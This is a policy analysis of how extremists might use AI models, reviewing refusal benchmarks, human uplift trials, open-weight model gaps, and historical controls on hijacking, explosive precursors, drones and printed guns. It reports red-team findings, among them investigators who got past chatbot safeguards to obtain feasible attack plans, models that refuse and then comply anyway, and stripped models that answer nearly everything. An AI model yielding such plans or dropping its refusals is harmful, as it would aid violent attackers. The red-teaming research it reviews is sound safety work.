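Extremists can get a language model far more easily than a capable robot. A better model makes them more dangerous only if it contains enough information to help, it answers instead of refusing, and the user can run it and act on the answer. A hosted chatbot may contain the information but refuse to give it. A small model with its safeguards removed will answer almost anything, but sometimes wrongly. Even a correct answer about laboratory work is of little use to someone without a laboratory.

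Most public tests measure whether models refuse. Refusal is the easiest thing to measure, since researchers need only a set of requests and somebody to grade the responses.

### Tests of refusal

The first benchmark built specifically for terrorist misuse appeared on 1 July 2026. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes a pilot that put almost 2,500 requests to 27 leading models, most of them open-weight. About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily turns up. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, the model first refused, then supplied the content anyway, so judging responses by their opening lines would overstate the models' safety.

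Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when the user gave a legitimate one, although the technical content was the same. Developers can't easily close this gap, because a chemist or police trainer who asks the same question may be telling the truth.

Two safety-stripped models in the pilot complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. They made up about 7 per cent of the sample, so the rate of usable help from ordinary models was probably a few percentage points below a third. The safest ordinary models were Anthropic's Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so openness did not separate safer models from less safe ones. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives or acquiring guns.

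Each request was a single question in English, and the pilot covered only 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse on the watchdog's list. Tech Against Terrorism calls the results a conservative floor, since a real user can try again after a refusal. This is a fair claim about how readily models comply, but less so about how dangerous they are, because an answer that looks useful to a grader may not work.

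By October 2026 the watchdog had tested more than 130 models, and three in five had failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it gave one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 on the benchmark. This standard is strict but defensible, because a persistent plotter needs only one good answer. The result can't be compared with the pilot's "a third" because that figure was a share of responses, not of models.

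The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that every model stripped of its safety training failed. One small Meta model scored 97 with the training and about 3 without it. The researchers also found more than 29,000 entries advertising unrestricted models on the largest model-sharing platform, over twice the total 10a Labs reached in March, though the two counts probably used different criteria. But apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models they tested.

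The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* explains that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and took the chatbots through 18 scenarios, including school shootings and synagogue bombings. They collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, ASIS International reports, and the two least safe helped in 97 and 100 per cent of theirs. The researchers had included clues that the chatbots could have picked up, such as racist and incel terms. Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its responses. A school shooting requires little technical knowledge, so a chatbot that discourages the user may do more good than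 one that only withholds facts.

The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, came closest to imitating a determined attacker. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes tests that spring of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators used two of them to plan bombings and the other two to plan attacks on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Each platform produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. ABC News reporter Siegel (2026), in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, writes that the investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

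GAO estimates that the platforms did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. But it tested each platform only once and does not report anyone trying the same task with a search engine, so the estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. A suspended account might also have alerted the police to a real plotter. All four companies told GAO they had improved their safeguards since the tests.

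None of these tests includes a person who tries to carry out the advice, so they don't measure whether someone could buy the materials, notice mistakes and keep their nerve. The pilot also left out long conversations and other languages. These omissions bias the results in different directions. Longer conversations would probably have produced more help, but requiring the plans to work would have disqualified some of that help.

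### Trials with people

Experiments that compare people with and without AI come closer to measuring uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the usual filters for dangerous biology switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

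So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But they trusted the models less as the weeks passed, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

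One explanation for the weak result is that beginners lacked tacit knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study with staff of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, counts uplift as real only when AI makes a beginner competent in practical skills. Another explanation is bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. Models from 2026 did better, so if bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result will soon be out of date. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn biosecurity specialists against relying on inexperience to stop misuse.

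AI helped novices far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so evidently many novices were not using them as effectively as they could. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

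### The web-search objection

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot compared models' answers with equivalent web searches, and 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. The comparison may overstate what the models add, because an automated search is a poor substitute for a person who has read forums for months. Sceptics object that a chatbot only repeats what is already on the web, and GAO accepts that the information in its attack plans was not new.

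The two biology trials better test the objection that models add little to what people can find online, because their control groups had internet access. Zhang and colleagues found that models had a large advantage over web access for answering hard questions, but Hong and colleagues found no clear advantage for completing laboratory work. The objection therefore looks weak for planning and design but stronger for making things.

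Hadley's reply, that small amounts of help add up over a long exchange, is harder to test, but the laboratory trial comes fairly close. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day. They got further than participants without it but didn't finish significantly more often. Among those with AI, heavier users did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for a comparison. That counts against the idea that technical help accumulates automatically, at least with mid-2025 models. This result doesn't apply to encouragement, which nobody could ethically test by experiment.

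### Four capabilities, ranked for fringe users

A capability matters more to fringe communities if many of their members could use it soon and if it provides something they lack. By these criteria, help with mass-casualty weapons matters least to them, although it would do the most harm if it succeeded.

| Rank | Capability | What it would replace | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable troubleshooting | An experienced helper | Lone attackers |
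| 2 | Carrying out long tasks | Time, patience and organisation | Small cells and extortionists |
| 3 | Cyber skills | A trained hacker | The Com |
| 4 | Help with mass-casualty weapons | Some specialist knowledge | People with training and equipment |

Reliable troubleshooting means working out from a beginner's vague description why something failed, and being right often enough that the beginner needn't check. Many of the drone and printed-gun projects described earlier stalled for lack of this help, and an extremist who asks for it on a hobbyist forum risks exposure. The models in the laboratory trial were not reliable enough to provide it, and novices could not easily tell. A model that could identify its own uncertain answers might therefore help a lone attacker more than one with greater factual knowledge.

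Agents are AI systems that carry out long series of steps with little supervision. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that they can now do some specialised biological design work by themselves, which lets a wider range of people use tools that once required an expert. Fringe users are more likely to use agents for tedious work, such as researching targets or keeping up false identities, than for biological design.

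The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on hacking. One model came 15th, but rivalled the leader when testers added software that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task. Booz Allen had not tested open-weight models with software optimised in this way, but thinks fully capable combinations already exist. A fringe community could therefore gain a capability without a new model.

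Cyber skills rank third because the Com already has members who could use them. The best public evidence on open-weight models is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI. The institutes had Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

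The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave Kimi K3 its initial access. The model failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of software attack, while the leading models succeeded about half the time. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. For the Com, that would mean more stolen accounts and private data to use for blackmail.

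Mass-casualty weapons rank last because advice is only one of many things fringe users lack. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and money but still achieved far less than it wanted. The people best able to act on a model's answers already have training. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The ranking would need to change if ordinary customers could pay an automated laboratory to do the practical work without checks.

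### The laboratories' own thresholds

AI companies set their capability thresholds mainly by the severity of the potential harm, so they rank mass-casualty weapons near the top. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In September 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*). Two months later, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests for these thresholds would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

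OpenAI drew a similar line in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training to create known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if it enables experts to develop highly dangerous new ones. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* focuses on whether a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected severe harm. All three companies have to judge how much help is too much, sometimes with little evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

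Reflection, an American developer, compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, which was already available. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the production of a dangerous virus with help from one of the two models. Beam gave less help, as scored against 14 indicators, but the result was not statistically significant and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. A developer can reasonably argue that a model adds little danger if a more helpful one is already public, but if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious developer sets the standard for the rest.

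Neither these thresholds nor government rules treat terrorism as a separate risk. Tech Against Terrorism complains that official reviews of new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. GNET adds that the EU AI Office's remit does not include terrorism as a specific AI risk. A model could therefore give useful advice on an attack with a knife or a car without approaching any company's highest-risk categories. This is partly sensible, since a company can hardly withhold a model because it can provide ordinary information about cars. Such requests have to be handled through refusals and monitoring instead.

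### From closed models to home computers

An extremist who wants a capable model that nobody can monitor must wait for an open-weight model with that capability, then for one that runs on a computer he can afford. The wait for open weights is now short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

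The estimated gap between open and closed models is somewhat longer for cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for models released up to June 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap near the top of AISI's more recent range. The two used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened. But AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large advances that closed models made in April 2026.

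Open models are improving quickly. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model in June, reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 in July.

Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer. Even at 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, roughly eleven times the memory of the most expensive MacBook Pro. Renting access to a large open model is cheap but less private. AISI estimates that a full run of the simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with another open model, and about $85 with the closed models in its comparison.

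The best guide to models that run at home is Epoch AI's earlier finding that a top gaming card could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months before. That suggests models as capable as those in the laboratory trial reached home computers between about December 2025 and the summer of 2026. The trial therefore roughly indicates what an extremist can run privately today. Models that match the more accurate ones of 2026 should mostly reach home computers during 2027, though help with troubleshooting in specialised subjects may take longer because small models store less knowledge.

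## Controls on the tools themselves

Developers can do nothing about a capable model once somebody has it on a home computer, so controls on open weights have to work before then. Governments have tried to keep other dangerous tools from attackers by searching airline passengers, restricting chemicals and suppressing files for 3D-printed guns, but they have seldom measured the results. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism strategies. Airport screening is the best-studied exception.

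### Airport screening

Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized or tried to seize American airliners 124 times. Koerner (2013) writes in *The Skies Belong to Us* that when a federal task force on hijacking first met in 1969, the airlines had enough political influence to block any measure that might inconvenience their customers. From 5 January 1973, the government required airlines to search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons. There were only 11 hijackings between then and September 1976.

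Other things changed at the same time. In February 1973 Cuba and the United States agreed to extradite or punish hijackers, whose favourite destination had long been Cuba. Hijackings outside the United States also fell, from 174 in 1968–1972 to 56 in the next four years, so hijacking may partly have been a fad that passed.

Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, tried to separate these causes. Using data up to the end of 1972, he estimated how hijackers responded to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then forecast how many hijackings there would have been without screening if the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level, and got 41 to 60 more than the 11 that occurred. The lower forecasts allow for the possibility that hijacking was a fad, which he measured by the number of hijackings abroad. He attributed a little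 over half of the reduction to screening before boarding, and the rest to a higher chance of capture afterwards.

Landes estimated the net cost of screening at about 26 cents per passenger, not counting time spent in queues. Because hijackings were rare even at their peak, this still came to between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a rational choice model*, examined 826 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985. Their estimates imply that the rate of attempts on flights from American airports fell by about 80 per cent after February 1973. They could not attribute the fall to metal detectors alone, because governments had introduced six major measures in two and a half years. A January 1972 order for tighter screening had not reduced American hijackings. For the 123 attempts with a terrorist motive, the estimated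 fall after 1973 was smaller and not statistically significant, although a sample that small could easily miss a real effect.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Stronger embassy defences led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the switch from hijacking to other complex attacks as one for one.

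CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, cites a review that pooled five studies of airport security. The review found about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds, with no significant effect on the total. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so their results aren't all independent.

The hijackers' motives help reconcile these findings. Most of the American ones wanted to reach Cuba or collect a ransom, and Dugan and colleagues found only five terrorist hijackings that began at American airports. Kidnapping was a useful alternative for groups that wanted hostages but of little use to someone trying to reach Cuba. Screening therefore worked best against people who were not terrorists, which is less encouraging for efforts to stop extremists by restricting one tool. Still, incident counts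 give the kidnapping of one diplomat the same weight as the hijacking of a full aircraft, so even one-for-one substitution may have left fewer people in danger.

Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism. However, hijackings to Cuba became less frequent after the Cuban government, which controlled the place where most of these hijackers wanted to land, made hijacking a crime in 1970.

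A change to the aircraft may also have helped stop a series of copycat hijackings. In late 1971 a hijacker parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom, and 17 others tried to copy him and failed. Engineers modified the rear doors of the aircraft involved so that they would not open in flight, and the attempts ended by the end of 1972. Long prison sentences probably contributed, but the new doors did not delay or inconvenience passengers.

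### Explosive precursors

Explosive precursors are chemicals with household or industrial uses that people can also use to make explosives. Since September 2014, EU law has barred private individuals from buying certain precursors above set concentrations, unless their country runs a licensing or registration scheme. Sellers must also report suspicious purchases.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) calls these rules a key factor in preventing terrorist attacks, but its evidence is mostly opinion, and the Commission itself describes the assessment as mainly qualitative. Of the national authorities that responded, 70 per cent thought the chemicals had become noticeably less available. Only 24 of the 273 businesses invited to complete a survey did so. Meanwhile, attacks with homemade explosives increased, and killed at least 195 people between November 2015 and May 2017. This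 doesn't prove that the rules failed, since Islamic State was directing a campaign in Europe at the time and there might have been more attacks without the rules.

More concretely, it found that annual police cases involving precursors fell by a third in one country that had seen many attempts at misuse. In 2015 a German shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped police stop a planned attack on a bicycle race in Frankfurt. The ban also seems to have inconvenienced ordinary people very little, because fewer than 1,000 applied for a licence in the whole EU. Most others had presumably found another product that worked.

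Some sales moved online, where controls were weaker and sellers were less likely to notice anything odd about a customer. The EU replaced the rules with stricter ones in 2019. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) states that a new evaluation was under way that November.

The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) describes the European evidence as preliminary and gives an older example of substitution. When authorities in Northern Ireland restricted individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its methods and caused as much damage as before. The National Academies therefore recommend controlling many chemicals together. Even these broader controls would leave gaps in the United States, where most explosives incidents involve commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks.

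An attacker who can't make a bomb may use a knife instead. The number of attacks would stay the same, but fewer people would usually die. This substitution is a partial success and a reason to judge controls by deaths and injuries as well as by the number of attacks.

### Drones

A manufacturer can program a drone to stay out of certain areas. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, introduced no-fly zones around airports in 2013 and extended them to parts of Iraq and Syria in 2017. Islamic State's drone programme collapsed that year for several reasons, so nobody can say how much the software contributed.

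In January 2025, days after a small drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, DJI stopped enforcing most of these zones in the United States and began showing pilots a warning instead. DJI argued that pilots should take responsibility for where they fly. A single company could easily impose or remove this control on millions of machines.

American owners have had to register most drones since December 2015, apart from several months in 2017 when a court suspended the rule for hobbyists. Most drones must now also broadcast their identity and position. Officials present these rules as a way to hold pilots accountable, and the rules do help police find careless hobbyists, but neither would stop someone planning a crime. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that many police agencies knew little about the broadcasts. Registration totals are a poor measure of whether the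 rules prevented anything, because they only show how many people complied.

### Gun files, kits and printers

In May 2013, almost immediately after the first printed pistol was released, the US State Department told the group behind it to take down the files because publishing them might break arms-export rules. Copies were already circulating widely. After years in court, the government issued rules in 2020 that require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly online. The design that extremists came to prefer appeared that same year, but in Germany.

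Nobody seems to have measured whether suppressing the files made them harder to find, but it evidently did not stop designers from improving them. Every EU country also forbids people to make guns without a licence, but Pauwels and Herbach found no case in which right-wing extremists caught making guns were charged with breaking licensing rules. Administrative controls have sometimes worked better. Shops' sales records for blank-firing and deactivated guns, for example, were crucial to police operations against workshops that converted them.

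In February 2026 the European Commission proposed a directive on gun trafficking. In *Commission proposes new rules to combat the trafficking of illicit firearms* (2026), the Commission names 3D printing as one of the developments that increase the risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for Directive on trafficking of illicit firearms*, the proposal covers the illicit creation, acquisition, possession and sharing of blueprints. eucrim reports that countries would have to set maximum sentences of at least eight years for trafficking and illicit manufacture, and collect a minimum set of data on seizures. The data could be as useful as the penalties because researchers could evaluate it.

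A possession offence lets police intervene before somebody finishes a gun, as they have in Britain, though it can't remove a file from the internet. It can also catch people who are merely curious, so how the law treats intent and research matters a great deal.

American controls on gun kits targeted a physical product. Several companies sold nearly finished parts, without serial numbers or background checks, that buyers could complete at home. Police asked federal agents to trace about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. A federal rule that took effect in August 2022 treats many of these kits as firearms, so sellers must have a licence, put serial numbers on the parts and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025.

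Traces rose to almost 26,000 in 2022 and about 27,500 in 2023. Growth had slowed sharply, but these figures depend on how many guns police find and submit, and a gun recovered in 2023 may be years old. The rule probably helped, but some cities were also suing kit companies, and the trace data can't show how much the rule contributed. Everytown counted just over 30 printed guns recovered in 20 American cities in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. Some people may have switched from kits to printers, but printing was becoming easier anyway.

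Officials have since sought controls on 3D printers. In 2025 Manhattan's district attorney urged manufacturers to add software that recognises gun parts and blocks their printing. New York's governor proposed in January 2026 to make such software compulsory, and legislators in California and Washington State introduced similar bills. Another New York bill would require a background check on anyone buying a printer capable of making a gun.

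Supporters can point to colour copiers, many of which have blocked the copying of banknotes since the 1990s. Central banks print a small pattern on their notes, and copier manufacturers build in a detector for it. Hardly any honest customers notice the block. Its effect on counterfeiting is hard to isolate because central banks were adding other security features at the same time.

Gun parts are much harder for software to recognise than banknotes. Central banks design their notes to be identified by machines, and every note of a given type looks the same. Gun designers have no wish to make detection easy, and gun parts come in many shapes, some of which resemble brackets or plumbing. A detector strict enough to be useful would probably block some harmless print jobs. There are also many more makers of 3D printers than there were of colour copiers, and hobbyists build their own. The software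 might still deter an impulsive teenager with a shop-bought printer. Checks on ammunition sales look more promising, because few people can make their own ammunition.

### Features of effective controls

| Control | Where it acts | Who must cooperate | Cost to ordinary users | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Boarding gate | Airlines and airports | About 26 cents a passenger, plus time | Large fall in hijackings, rise in other attacks |
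| EU precursor limits | Point of sale | Many shops and websites | Low for most people | Mostly opinion |
| Drone no-fly software | Inside the aircraft | One dominant maker | Some lawful flights refused | Not isolated |
| Suppression of gun files | Websites | Everyone with a copy | Limits on speech and research | None shown |
| US rule on gun kits | Point of sale | A limited number of sellers | Background check | Slower growth in recoveries |
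| Banknote detection | Inside the copier | Few manufacturers | Almost none | Not isolated |

Airport screening took place at a physical point every hijacker had to pass through, needed the cooperation of fairly few companies, and burdened each passenger little enough that the public put up with it. The kit rule shares these features to a lesser degree, and controls on gun files have none of them. These features help predict whether a control will reduce use of a particular tool, but whether violence also falls depends on what else the attacker can use.

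Like files for 3D-printed guns, open weights are hard to control once they are public. They are easier to control before release, because only a small number of companies can afford to train the most capable models.

### Filtering and tamper resistance

A developer can remove dangerous material from the data used to train a model. The model then has little dangerous knowledge, whereas safety training teaches a model to withhold what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights by filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtered models knew far less about that subject but performed about as well on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing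 required.

This is the most encouraging result so far for open weights, but the models were small and the subject was narrow. Filtering also gave little protection when the model could get the missing information from another source. It suits specialised knowledge about mass-casualty weapons, which a developer can remove without much effect on the model's other abilities, although some of that knowledge might be useful to biologists. The capabilities that fringe communities are most likely to use are target research, blackmail and general troubleshooting. Filtering can't do much about these because they draw on the same knowledge as many legitimate tasks.

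Other researchers have tried to train models so that later changes don't undo their safeguards. Early papers reported strong resistance, but in 2024 Qi and colleagues showed that some of these defences failed after small changes to the test conditions. Kuo, Yadav and Smith reported in May 2026 that defences against harmful fine-tuning were still vulnerable to simple attacks. Such training is not yet reliable enough to be the only protection for a dangerous capability.

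### Testing before release

People will strip an open model of its safety training, so its developer needs to know what the model can do without that training. Before OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it tested this by removing the larger model's refusals and training it further in biology and hacking, to approximate what a well-resourced attacker might achieve. The altered model remained below the company's "High" capability threshold and did worse than one of OpenAI's closed models. In biology it was slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI had postponed the release for more safety testing.

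The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, but they had no power to delay the release. Its developer, Moonshot, offered it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. The institutes published their assessment of its hacking skills a week later, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

The law mostly requires developers to assess risks and disclose what they have done. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including open ones, to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Less powerful open models are exempt from some of the paperwork. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review before release, but it focuses mainly on cyber capability.

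VOX-Pol recommends that developers test for the different ways jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic networks use AI, and that they publish the results. It criticises evaluations that group all violent extremist content together. The recommended tests would be more informative about current misuse than another set of weapons questions, but developers would still decide whether to publish the weights of a model that did poorly.

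### Model hosts and rented computers

A model-sharing platform can refuse stripped models, remove them or make them harder to find. Removing a popular model seldom gets rid of it, because other people's copies survive. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 73 repackaged versions of one stripped model that a company had commissioned.

When one host bans image models, users can move them to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, a popular sharing site banned models that imitate real people. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to the largest model-sharing platform.

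Hosts have more influence over how convenient stripped models are. A service that stopped offering such models by default, or a platform that acted against the few accounts behind most of the compressed copies, might put off casual users, but committed users would keep looking. Security researchers who need these models could apply for access, though this would take time and mean giving up some privacy.

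Companies that rent out computing power control the hardware that the largest open models need in large amounts. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. That approach suits large training projects, but an extremist who only wants to use a small model may need just one rented processor for an hour, and his account would look much like a student's.

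Checks would be more practical for businesses that knowingly sell access to models stripped of their safeguards. They could verify customers and respond to police requests, as sellers of other risky products do. Inspecting everyone's rented computers would be much more intrusive. A hospital, for example, may choose an open model because it doesn't want another company reading its records. The protection is also temporary, because models of similar ability can run on home computers within months.

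### The case for and against open release

Open weights let people use AI without depending on a few companies. A hospital can keep its records in-house, a small country can run a capable model under its own laws, and researchers can examine a model's internal workings. Much of the research on removing and strengthening safeguards would be impossible without open models. In July 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them and recommended monitoring the risks. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged the release of open models.

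Restrictions in one country would also achieve little if developers elsewhere kept releasing open models. About half of the models newly stripped of their safeguards already derive from Chinese ones. American limits could push law-abiding companies towards the same foreign models that extremists would use.

The main argument against open release is that it can't be undone. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US Commerce Department had used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and that the company restored them on 1 July. The withdrawal was possible because the models were hosted. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in an open model a month after release, the only remedy is to prepare for misuse.

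The evidence on extremists doesn't support a general ban on publishing open models. Most extremists use hosted chatbots, and no known attack has depended on an open model. The case is stronger for a narrow rule against publishing the weights of any model that, with its safeguards removed, gives substantial help with mass-casualty weapons. Even a delay in publication would have some value, because it would give laboratories, software companies and police time to prepare. The rule would need agreement between the United States and China to work well, and someone other than the developer would have to check the tests.

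### Robots

Robots are easier to control than model weights because somebody has to manufacture and ship each one. Relatively few companies make capable legged robots and humanoids. They can ask what a customer wants a machine for, require an account to activate it, and disable it if someone reports it stolen.

In October 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also said they would review customers' plans where possible. The promise is voluntary and doesn't bind buyers or other manufacturers. By 2024 an American company was selling a four-legged robot with a flamethrower on its back.

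A modest addition, based on the precursor rules, would be to require sellers to report suspicious orders. Such reports might have drawn attention to the IBACS network's repeated orders for the same parts. An identity check would add little to the price of a humanoid that costs thousands of dollars, but it would be a greater nuisance on a cheap drone. It would not cover second-hand sales unless the new owner had to register.

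Manufacturer controls also create a risk, because a hacker who took over the connection a company uses to disable its robots remotely might control thousands of machines in people's homes. The safest design would let the company stop a robot but not steer it or watch through its cameras.

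## Action against networks, platforms and users

Most dual-use tools have far more harmless users than violent ones, so police and online platforms often act against extremists and their meeting places rather than the tools. Deplatforming is the removal of people or communities from an online service. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that researchers have not yet agreed on whether it works. They disagree partly because some studies measure what happens on the service that imposed the ban, while others follow the banned users elsewhere.

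### Islamic State on Telegram

In October 2018 and November 2019, Europol led two campaigns to disrupt jihadist networks on Telegram, a messaging app with public channels that can reach thousands of people. CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* compared the results using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. The first campaign had a modest effect. After the second, posting fell sharply and was still low when the study ended.

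Supporters opened 12 new channels after the 2018 campaign, which lasted 302 days on average, and 105 after the 2019 campaign, which lasted 14 days on average. The later channels posted about 57 times a day, compared with fewer than five for the earlier ones. Multiplying these averages gives very roughly 800 posts over the life of a later channel and 1,400 for an earlier one. The later channels therefore still published a lot, but their followers had to find a new one about every two weeks.

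CREST attributes the difference to sustained pressure and to police action in several countries alongside the online removals. Islamic State was also weaker by then, having lost its last Syrian territory in March 2019 and its leader that October, so its supporters may have had less to post about. The difference is also hard to measure. Online Jihad's *The Shift in Platform Exploitation Over Time* (2020) warns that Telegram data downloaded weeks or years after the event can mislead because removals and the groups' own purges leave gaps.

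Supporters then tried several other apps. One legal objection to such campaigns is that companies remove channels at the request of police without a judge deciding that the material was illegal. Researchers may also lose evidence of crimes along with the propaganda.

### Banned communities that moved

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared two communities' activity in the 120 days before and after they moved from Reddit to their own websites. One community supported Donald Trump, and Reddit had stopped most of its members from posting. The other was an incel forum that Reddit had banned.

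| Community | Users before | Users after | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

Both communities lost a large part of their audience, and fewer newcomers arrived each day. When the communities moved, daily posting fell 55 per cent from its earlier average among the Trump supporters and 73 per cent among the incels. But the drop did not last among the incels, who wrote about 15 per cent more in the 120 days after the ban than in the 120 days before it, with an eighth as many people.

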